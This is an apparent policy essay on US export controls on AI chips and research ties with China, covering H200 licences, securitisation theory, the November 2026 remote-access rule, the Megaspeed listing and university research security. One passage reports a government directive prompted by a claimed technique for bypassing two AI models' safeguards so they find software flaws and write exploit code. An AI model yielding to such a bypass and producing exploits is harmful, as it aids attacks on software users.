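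Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says work with the Chinese military, and together they account for 31 per cent of the chips approved. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls, called that share "astonishing" in Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* and doubted that the Commerce Department had reviewed the security risks seriously.

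The overlap is less damning than it sounds, because being on the Pentagon's list doesn't by itself stop a company from buying American chips. Some buyers were also added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes. But there are other signs of haste. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people say that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

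Under the individual licences described in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026), Nvidia could send 75,000 chips each to Alibaba and Tencent, and AMD could send 75,000 to the ride-hailing company Didi and a similar number to a Tencent subsidiary. Because the figure recurs so often, officials may have capped the number of chips each seller could send to each buyer. The records mark all of these orders as approved but "not shipped".

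By May, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal", as Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. That figure covers the whole Hopper generation, not only the H200, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) reports.

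Republic World, citing Reuters, adds that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding permission to import them in bulk. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Most of those chips therefore can't have counted as sales that quarter. On 17 November, days after Huang resigned, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. It gave no reason. Most of the chips BIS had approved had probably not reached a Chinese data centre by then.

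### The argument that sales keep China dependent

Those who favour selling think it hurts Huawei more than it helps the Chinese army. Most AI developers write their programs with CUDA, a set of software tools that works on Nvidia's chips. A laboratory that switches to Huawei has to rewrite and retest its code. As long as Chinese laboratories can buy from Nvidia, they have little reason to switch, and Huawei loses revenue and the help of their engineers, who would have found faults in its products. Nvidia also earns money to spend on its next chip.

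Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", in a television interview quoted in Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared American chips to the dollar, as a standard that benefits the country that issues it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China*. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, led the supporters of chip sales inside the White House. They also argued that the risk was small because the chips for sale were generations behind the best, as Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports.

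The argument was new to Washington. Phenomenal World notes that when the administration asked for advice on AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company dared suggest selling leading American chips to China. But Benson sees in the argument an older, post-Cold War logic, which held that exports were good business, and even better if they made foreigners rely on American technology.

In defending the sales, Huang said China's armed forces would avoid Nvidia's chips because "they simply can't rely on it", given that Washington could cut off the supply. But a Chinese internet company faces the same risk, and so does a government planning for the whole economy. The sales give the United States leverage only if Chinese buyers are willing to depend on American chips, and Beijing was already discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's products. Lutnick's remark made this reluctance worse.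 Officials who want to make a country's developers dependent would also not normally limit them to old chips in rationed quantities, as the rule does.

### The argument that sales build up a rival

Politicians from both parties opposed the sales. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, said the United States should "starve China of the compute they need to compete", in a statement the House Foreign Affairs Committee published with Mast's bill to restrict the sales. Two senior Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, demanded the licence records in December 2025 because of the chip's military applications (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025). Former officials from Trump's first term had already written to Lutnick to condemn the release of the H20.

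Their best evidence is about the chips China can't make for itself. In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) argued that Huawei's 910D chip was a step backwards from its 910C, which had relied on parts illegally obtained from Taiwan. The committee also cited a Wall Street Journal report that China was so short of advanced chips that the government was rationing the output of SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker. A witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, told Congress that this shortage was the "central bottleneck" stopping China from overtaking the United States in AI (FDD, 2026).

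If the opponents are right about the shortage, Trump's reason for selling the H200 looks weak, at least in the short run. Huawei can sell every chip it makes, so American chips add to China's supply rather than displace Chinese ones. The claim that the H200 is generations old doesn't answer this either, because Chinese buyers care whether it is better than the alternatives in China. The argument for selling becomes stronger if Chinese factories can soon meet demand, since Nvidia would then be taking orders away from Huawei. Both sides are therefore forecasting Chinese manufacturing, and Huang's forecast was not very stable. In November 2025 he said that China would win the AI race, then revised this to say that it was "nanoseconds behind".

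Opponents of the sales have shown less about military use. Mast called the chips "the cutting edge of warfare" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), and said that their customers, Alibaba and Tencent, help China to spy. That may be so, but a company's links to the armed forces don't show what it would do with a particular batch of processors. Under the dual-use argument from 2022, officials shouldn't wait for such proof. That argument applies equally to the H200, and the administration never explained why it still treated the argument as decisive for the B30A but no longer found it persuasive for the H200.

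### Was this desecuritisation?

When a president lets a company sell a product that his officials had forbidden, he might seem to have desecuritised it, that is, returned it to ordinary politics and commerce. Hansen (2011), in *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, reviewed the studies that use the term and found four different processes. She distinguishes them by what happens to the division between friend and enemy, and by how far the issue becomes open to public debate.

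Hansen calls one of them change through stabilisation. Her model is détente, the easing of the Cold War, in which the two blocs accepted each other as legitimate and slowly moved their competition away from security while the conflict remained in the background. The trade truce of 2025 looks similar, and Benson expected a short-term economic détente. But détente in Hansen's sense requires officials to talk less about security. BIS justified the January rule by "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. It also claimed an exemption from Trump's order on cutting regulation, arguing that the rule's main direct benefit was to national security. Ten months later it tightened the controls on chips for data centres abroad.

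In replacement, one threat fades as another takes its place. One of Hansen's examples is Turkey, which came to see Syria and Iran as less dangerous while it grew more worried about northern Iraq. When Washington shifted its attention from Hopper chips to Blackwell ones, it still feared Chinese computing power but set the threshold higher. This is much closer to the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan had rejected in 2022 than to replacement.

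Rearticulation is a more fundamental change, because the parties politically resolve the grievance that made the issue a threat. Hansen gives the example of the Danish-German border, which the two countries fought over in the nineteenth century. A referendum in 1920 and fair treatment of the minorities on each side eventually made it an ordinary border. An equivalent for chips might be an agreement on military uses of AI that both governments could verify. The screening conditions are a poor substitute, because they bind the customers, not the Chinese army. The dependence argument gives the sales a new meaning, but its premise is still that China is a rival the United States should keep under control.

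Silencing means that an issue, or the people affected by it, drops out of the discussion. Hansen takes the idea from Megan MacKenzie's study of Sierra Leone, where aid programmes after the civil war described women who had fought as victims and camp followers, so gave them less help than the men. Nobody silenced the argument about chips in this way. Confidential licence records kept individual sales out of the debate until Mast published the records, but the secrecy didn't stop anyone from calling the chips a threat.

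The H200 decision therefore has some features of stabilisation and replacement but is not a good example of either. A decision to take the H200 off the control list would have fitted the theory more easily. Nvidia could then have sold the chip to China without BIS approval.

### A security claim with a price

Another reading is that the administration kept the security claim because it was useful in bargaining. A ban on an ordinary product would have been hard to justify, whereas BIS can relax export controls as freely as it imposes them, and it issued the January rule without public comment. On this reading, the government needs to keep officially treating the chips as dangerous, because it can charge for exceptions only while there is a rule.

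The H20 fits the bargaining explanation well, because the administration blocked its sale to China, used the block in negotiations, and lifted it when China supplied more rare earths. Under the checklist for judging a security framing, trading a measure away for a commercial concession is a sign that the framing has failed. Bessent came close to admitting such a trade, although he was speaking after the event and had an interest in making a retreat look clever. Rare earths also have military uses, so the concession wasn't purely commercial.

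The H200 sale is harder to explain as a trade concession. Trump announced it after a summit, but it is unclear what China gave in return, and China then restricted imports of the chip, so it can't have valued the concession very highly. The 25 per cent charge came out of the chip trade itself. Revenue is also unlikely to have been the main motive, because even a charge on the full $2.4 billion of sales would have raised $600 million, which is very little for the federal government. Huang's months of lobbying and the dependence argument probably explain more. Kessler used that argument to defend the rule, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

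The main evidence that security concerns still limited sales is the administration's refusal to allow the B30A. Nvidia wanted to sell it, and the administration had considered allowing a weakened Blackwell chip and could have traded it at a summit. A government interested only in payment would have named a price. The thresholds in the January rule also separate chips by computing power, not by what the seller will pay. Officials most likely regarded Blackwell chips as too dangerous to sell and Hopper chips as an acceptable risk, and found that they could bargain over the Hopper chips.

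Austin and Beaulieu-Brossard (2017) propose in *(De)securitisation dilemmas* that securitisation and desecuritisation can happen simultaneously, and the reaction in Congress suggests how. A charge does not stop a chip from helping an army, so a legislator who believed the original warning would see a payment as proof that the White House no longer believed it. In January 2026 Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for his bill despite opposition from the White House (Roll Call, 2026). The bill would make the administration notify Congress before such exports and let Congress block them. Legislators had responded similarly to the satellite scandal of 1998. Trump's bargaining made the H200 more of an ordinary product for the companies that sold it, while giving his critics in Congress a new reason to treat chip exports as a matter of survival.

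## How did the controls spread to rented computing and AI models?

While Washington argued over which AI chips China could buy, Chinese companies were renting better ones. The January 2026 rule rationed H200s and kept the presumption of denial for Blackwell chips, but it did not limit how many Blackwells a Chinese company could use over the internet in someone else's data centre. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* describes this gap, much of which BIS closed in November 2026. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had gone further by controlling access to two AI models for 18 days.

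### Why renting a chip was not an export

American export law developed to control things that cross borders. A Chinese laboratory that rents chips abroad sends its data and code to the data centre and downloads the results, which may include a finished AI model. The chips do not move, and the laboratory is not shown how they work. BIS considered such arrangements in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The cloud industry relied widely on these opinions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes BIS's reasoning that a company providing computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

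This mattered little while Chinese companies could buy the chips. After October 2022, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In October 2023, BIS required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS didn't say whether a Malaysian company that bought chips to rent to a Chinese company was buying them "for" that company, and many companies assumed it wasn't.

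The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies could also rent from data centres in the United States, and some probably did. Carnegie's researchers think the companies preferred other countries because American authorities can gather intelligence more easily inside the United States.

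The Institute for Progress estimates that chips rented remotely could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. These projections are rough because cloud providers don't publish how much computing they rent to Chinese customers, and apparently don't tell the US government either.

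BIS could have acted earlier without any new law. When it licensed chips for a foreign data centre, it could have set conditions on who could rent them. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials held back because they didn't yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

### Three earlier attempts

In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would also have had to report any foreigner who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. BIS based the proposal on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015, so it didn't need to show that renting was an export. Under the proposal, officials would mainly have learned who was renting. BIS had not made it final when President Biden left office. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (June 2026), from the Center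 for a New American Security, another think tank, still called the lack of oversight a "glaring gap".

Members of Congress tried to change the law with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to anything already subject to its regulations. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law by mid-November. BIS had lobbied for the bill, which later proved awkward because asking for the power suggested that BIS didn't already have it.

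By then people in Washington were describing the change in nearly the same words as securitisation theory. That summer the American Action Forum, a policy institute, wrote that limiting rivals' access to computing had "evolved from an issue of technological competition into a national security priority".

The third attempt clarified a 2023 requirement that exporters get a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies, including their subsidiaries in, say, Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into a new section of the regulations, so when the Trump administration abandoned the rule, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. Moving the requirement had also made it stricter, since BIS could now penalise exporters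 who didn't know that the buyer had a Chinese parent, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026).

Data centres that already had such chips could keep using them "until further notice". The guidance did not mention a Malaysian owner with Chinese tenants.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November. Reports differ on when it took effect because lawyers wrote their first briefings before the rule appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the effective date depended on that publication. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), from 1 December, gives the effective date as 19 November.

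In the announcement, published in its *News and Updates* (2026), BIS used the term "super intelligence (SI) chips" for the processors it had previously called AI chips. The rule defines "SI tool" broadly enough to include a program that recommends shoes to online shoppers.

The rule allows renting, but exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that certain companies have, or will have, remote access there to more than 12 million TPP of computing. This applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. According to National Law Review, 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed the limit. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice that limit each year without a licence.

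For comparison, DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so a laboratory just under the limit would need about five months to do the same work. A threshold at this level delays a project of that size but doesn't prevent it.

BIS counts separate data centres as one if they pool their work, so a Chinese company can't split a training run between two linked sites. It could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would work well for answering users' questions but poorly for training one large model.

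BIS applied export law to a service by using an existing category, the transfer of goods within a foreign country. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after its chips have arrived, BIS treats the new use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. The owner is responsible even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. If BIS counts from 19 November 2026, that period would end on 17 February 2027. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

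Chip sellers must now obtain their data centre customers' checks on tenants, including who owns or controls them, and keep the records for BIS. If a data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use. The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a tenant from an unrestricted country trains a model for a Chinese company. BIS exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems if the exporter reports it.

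A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS chose these countries because it saw a higher risk that chips sent there would reach forbidden buyers. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the chips, quantities and parties involved to BIS each month. Holland & Knight note that BIS imposed a similar requirement on the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce also warned it might restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

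The exemption for American operators lets an American cloud company bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but the company still needs one to rent them to Chinese customers above the 12 million limit. The rule does not cover the same company's data centres in Virginia, because the chips there were not exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without the BIS permission required in Malaysia. Officials might reasonably worry less about domestic computing because they can watch it, but they never finished the 2024 proposal that would have let them identify the customers.

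BIS also claimed that much of this had been illegal all along, because the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule covered any data centre where one Chinese remote user used more than half the computing. It told companies that had broken the rule to report themselves. An article in the National Law Review called the reasoning "regulatory prestidigitation".

WilmerHale's lawyers doubt that BIS has the authority for everything in the rule, given BIS's earlier opinions and its support for the Remote Access Security Act. BIS has a decent reply for new exports, since it has long made licences depend on how the buyer will use the goods, and renting them to a Chinese company is one such use. The reply is weaker for chips that a foreign company imported legally years ago and still uses for the same tenants.

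### Megaspeed and the power to name a threat

BIS's announcement described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates defence and foreign policy for the president. Agencies don't normally attribute their own rules to other parts of the government, and WilmerHale's lawyers took the phrase as a sign that officials had disagreed about issuing it. Some of them were already arguing publicly over Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore that had bought Nvidia chips.

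American authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible breaches of export controls, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. Officials suspected Megaspeed of helping Chinese companies get restricted chips. Megaspeed denied this and said that BIS, the Malaysian authorities and Nvidia had all inspected it and found nothing illegal, though none of them has publicly confirmed that.

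From autumn 2025, White House and intelligence officials pressed Commerce to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*, which draws on Axios reporting. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly resisted because a listing could worsen trade tensions with China. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and national security adviser, sent Lutnick a memorandum about the company in May 2026, but Commerce still did not act. Commerce denied that Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued about Megaspeed in the White House on 5 November.

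Eight days later Bessent complained on television that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative all wanted Megaspeed listed, but that "Commerce…has the pen" (Hindustan Times, *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*). Formally, a committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, chooses the names and can add one by majority vote. The Treasury, State and Defense could therefore have outvoted Commerce. But Commerce chairs the committee and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the list, which seems to have mattered more than the votes.

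On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not say that any chips had been diverted (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). These were the first additions to the list since October 2025 (Fakti.bg, *Nvidia scandal widens*). Alibaba, which owns one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, called that company's inclusion a mistake. Investigations in Singapore and the United States were continuing on 24 November (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026).

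Senior officials with access to intelligence raised the alarm in this dispute, but they had to persuade another department, which had the power to act and didn't for about a year. In November, BIS finally acted on a risk that other officials had been describing since 2025. Publicity seems to have prompted the change more than evidence did, though investigators may have found something they haven't published.

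Neither Treasury nor Commerce had a consistent position on how dangerous the chips were, so their quarrel was not simply one of security against trade. Much of it was over who had the right to decide. In the same television interview, Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had called the H20 ban a negotiating chip, said Trump had made it clear that China should receive no Nvidia chips better than the A100, although BIS had by then approved sales of hundreds of thousands of H200s.

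### The June 2026 directive on AI models

The Commerce Department had asserted an even broader power that summer. On 12 June 2026 it wrote to Anthropic, an American AI developer, requiring a licence before any foreigner could use the company's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered people in allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials used an "is-informed" letter, with which the department privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules may not cover. Nvidia had received its order about the A100 in much the same way in 2022.

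The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said this meant recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Mayer Brown's lawyers, citing press reports, write that another American company had warned senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. A user who did so could reportedly have the models find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that it had seen only a narrow technique, which had found minor flaws that rival models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent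 process set out in law. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to everyone.

Commerce gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One was its power under the 2018 Act to put interim controls on emerging technologies. The other was a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence services, which the regulations tie to particular countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence, but they know of no precedent for using that rule to require a licence for every foreigner. Officials were also treating a conversation with a model over the internet as an export of technology, contrary to BIS's published opinions on cloud software.

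On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later he wrote in a letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that the company no longer needed a licence for either model. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the end of the dispute a "fragile truce". One customer, an American firm with staff in Canada, had already sued to overturn the directive, but Commerce withdrew it before any court ruled on its legality.

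Some observers suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in February. The administration had also boasted until then of its hands-off approach to AI models. But on the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. This is some evidence that officials were worried about a class of models and not only about Anthropic, even though they sent an order to no other company.

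### From chips to services to models

| Date | What needed permission | Whose use officials wanted to limit | Stated danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sending a chip to China | Anyone in China | Weapons, military decisions and surveillance |
| October 2023 | Sending a chip anywhere for a Chinese-headquartered company | Chinese companies and their subsidiaries | The same, plus evasion |
| June 2026, withdrawn | Letting a foreigner use either of two models | Every foreigner | No details given; reportedly cyberattacks |
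| November 2026 | Supplying or using chips to serve Chinese companies remotely | Chinese companies above 12 million TPP | Evasion of the existing controls |

The argument officials made in 2022 about the threat from China still applies to much of what BIS did about rented computing. They said they feared what China would do with advanced computing, and a model is equally capable whether it is trained in Malaysia or Shanghai. If anything, a rule on shipments was always an imperfect way to address that fear.

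But a rented chip is less useful to an army than one it owns. The provider can switch it off, and it would be reckless for an army to use a commercial server in Singapore to plan missile strikes. The more plausible military danger is that a company trains a model abroad and the armed forces later use it at home. The argument for the November rule therefore depends less on the weapons BIS listed in 2022 than on Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead in computing. That wish doesn't explain the exemption for recommendation systems, which earn Chinese internet companies a good deal of money. BIS apparently still thought some Chinese uses of the chips were harmless.

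Officials also justified the rule as a "logical extension of existing controls", in a passage quoted by The Vanguard USA, and said it was meant to stop companies from getting round those controls. By the logic of routine, they only had to show that the old rule had a loophole. Each extension may be sensible, but nobody has to ask whether the original danger is large enough to justify the newest extension.

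The model directive doesn't fit the 2022 claim nearly as well. It applied to people who were neither Chinese nor soldiers. The reported fear was that a user could use the model to attack computer networks, which is closer to the concern in the Diffusion Rule that amateurs could make chemical weapons. A technique for getting past a model's safeguards works just as well for an American criminal, and export law doesn't cover an American who uses the model at home. Commerce could reply that foreign intelligence services are the most dangerous users and that export law was the only quick tool it had. That would explain why officials used export law, but a domestic safety law would have suited the problem better.

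Both 2026 measures meet Salter's test, because officials found new powers in old law, but they differ in how long they lasted. The directive cut off access for American users and an American company overnight, and Commerce dropped it within three weeks. The November rule falls mostly on foreign data centres and Chinese tenants, who have less influence in Washington, although chip sellers will also lose some business.

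The November rule also deleted the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. As of early December 2026, no American export control applies specifically to the models trained on chips such as H100s, although a data centre in Malaysia needs American permission to rent 758 H100s to a Chinese company. Commerce could still impose a model control on a single developer by sending another letter.

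## How did joint research with China become a security question?

Export controls limit the chips that a Chinese AI laboratory can buy or rent, but its staff can still read American papers on training models and write new ones with professors at American universities. From 1985 the American government deliberately left such exchange open. Since 2018 officials have been narrowing it, mostly without changing export law. They have used prosecutions, grant application forms, and a list of foreign institutions that universities must avoid if they want Pentagon funding.

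### The settlement of 1985

In the early 1980s, American officials feared that some of the Western technology reaching Soviet forces came from universities. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research, sponsored a study by the National Academy of Sciences. The academy's panel, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found in 1982 that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities or open publication.

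President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189, published as *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Agencies had to consider whether to classify such research before awarding a grant, and had to classify any project they thought was dangerous. If an agency didn't classify the work, it could not restrict how researchers conducted or reported it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

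Reagan's officials accepted that the Soviet threat was real, but they argued that openness made the country safer, because its security depended on its lead in science and science needed a free exchange of ideas. They also made research harder to restrict by requiring that it be classified first. Classified work needs locked rooms and vetted staff, and many universities refuse it, so an official had to think a particular subject was worth the trouble.

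The final phrase about statutes worried some scientists. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called it a loophole, because the memorandum sent to the Cabinet with the directive stressed that agencies could still use other laws to control unclassified information. For a long time the Pentagon gave this loophole little weight. In 2008 Under Secretary John Young told defence agencies not to put security restrictions on unclassified fundamental research, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* (2008). His successor, Ashton Carter, repeated that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism".

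### What the exclusion covers

Export regulations contain a version of the same policy, called the fundamental research exclusion. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) lists its conditions. The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics, its results must be of a kind ordinarily published in the field, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. If they also intend to publish the knowledge that results, the dual-use controls do not cover it, even when one of the researchers is a Chinese citizen.

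Suppose a professor in Illinois and a Chinese doctoral student invent a faster way to train AI models and plan to post the method online. They don't need a licence to work on it together. If a chip company lends them a confidential design, that design stays under export control. The results may also come under control if the company can veto publication, though letting it check a draft for its own secrets or patentable ideas usually doesn't have this effect. The exclusion covers only knowledge and software, so mailing a controlled chip to the student's old laboratory in Beijing is an ordinary export.

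The exclusion also doesn't require government agencies to pay for the research. Most of the newer restrictions are conditions on federal money, so officials have been able to leave the exclusion in place while it protects less and less of what researchers do.

### Prosecutors and grant forms

The Justice Department began the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. When prosecutors turned to universities, they mostly charged researchers with hiding from American agencies that they had Chinese jobs or funding, not with stealing anything.

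Several of the best-known cases collapsed. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, went on trial on charges of concealing a Chinese post while working on NASA grants. The jury couldn't agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2022. A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three and an appeals court overturned the last. But prosecutors won a conviction against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. He was sentenced to the two days he had already spent in jail and six months of home confinement.

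*The Trap of Securitizing Science*, an essay by the research policy scholars Shih and Wagner, cites a count of about 160 indictments under the US Justice Department's China Initiative. It says that few of the charges or convictions concerned national security, and some were for animal smuggling. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, after critics said it had missed the real problem and encouraged racist stereotypes about Asian American academics. Some members of Congress want to revive it, according to AP's *China and the US have long collaborated in 'open research'*.

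The prosecutors had nonetheless made undeclared ties to China grounds for suspicion in themselves. They did not need to show that Hu's or Chen's research was sensitive, because the alleged offence was failing to disclose those ties. That suspicion continued after the initiative ended.

In January 2021, six days before he left office, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which told agencies to protect government-funded research from foreign interference. The Biden administration kept it and wrote the detailed guidance, which requires applicants for federal grants to declare all support for their research, domestic or foreign, in money or in kind. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must run security programmes that cover areas such as foreign travel. In 2022 Congress also banned federally funded researchers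 from taking part in "malign" foreign talent recruitment programmes, meaning schemes that pay scientists to move their knowledge or loyalties to a rival state.

The Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies* (2026), an overview for legislators, describes the research security framework as largely about finding risks in researchers' relationships and behaviour. *Risk Determination and Mitigation NSPM-33*, from the federal standards agency NIST, lists foreign education, foreign publications, awards and conferences among its risk factors, although these are also ordinary signs of a successful scientific career.

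Diplomats took a different approach from the grant agencies, continuing to restrict cooperation by subject. The United States and China had had a science and technology agreement since 1979, which Washington let lapse in August 2024. That December the two governments renewed it for five years, but limited it to basic research between government bodies and excluded critical and emerging technologies such as AI. The agreement has little direct effect on professors, who never needed it to write papers with colleagues in China.

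### From the subject to the partner

In a 2018 law, Congress told the Pentagon to list foreign institutions linked to the misuse of American research. By July 2026, this Section 1286 list included 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. On 17 August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities, including Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, to review their ties to the listed institutions and report back within two weeks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Research-Security Audits at 30 Academic Institutions*. The universities had to complete the audits to stay eligible for federal research money.

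Pentagon policy now forbids spending on any fundamental research that involves a listed institution, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026). This departs sharply from Young's 2008 instruction. The department could reply that a statute created the list, which would put the policy within the 1985 exception, and that refusing to fund a project is not the same as forbidding it. Both points are fair, but for a laboratory that depends on Pentagon grants, the effect is nearly the same.

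An American mathematician with a Pentagon grant might work on optimisation with a colleague in China. Under the 1985 directive, an official would have decided whether the mathematics should be secret and, if not, would have had no further say. Under NSPM-33, the official also asks who else supports the mathematician. Under the current policy, the official looks up the colleague's employer, and if it is on the list, the Pentagon can't fund the project, whatever its subject. If the colleague moves to an unlisted university, the Pentagon can fund the same work again.

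With chips, officials went the other way in 2022, from restricting named customers to restricting the product itself. An exporter can look up a chip's speed, but an idea in optimisation has no comparable measure, and the same idea may help recommend shoes or guide a missile. Once researchers publish it, officials can't keep it from anyone. A list of partners is easy to check, but it covers the whole of a large university, so a linguist there is as forbidden as a missile engineer.

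In October the Pentagon announced more than 80 "termination-related actions" at the 30 universities, according to Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). Some were "precautionary terminations" involving institutions that weren't on the list, but the Pentagon didn't say how many of the actions involved listed institutions. It praised seven universities for going "above and beyond". One of them, the University of North Carolina, ended a non-research partnership, a study abroad programme with Fudan University in Shanghai, according to *Pentagon Orders Universities to Cut Ties With Chinese Military*, published by AMAC, a conservative advocacy group that supports the audits.

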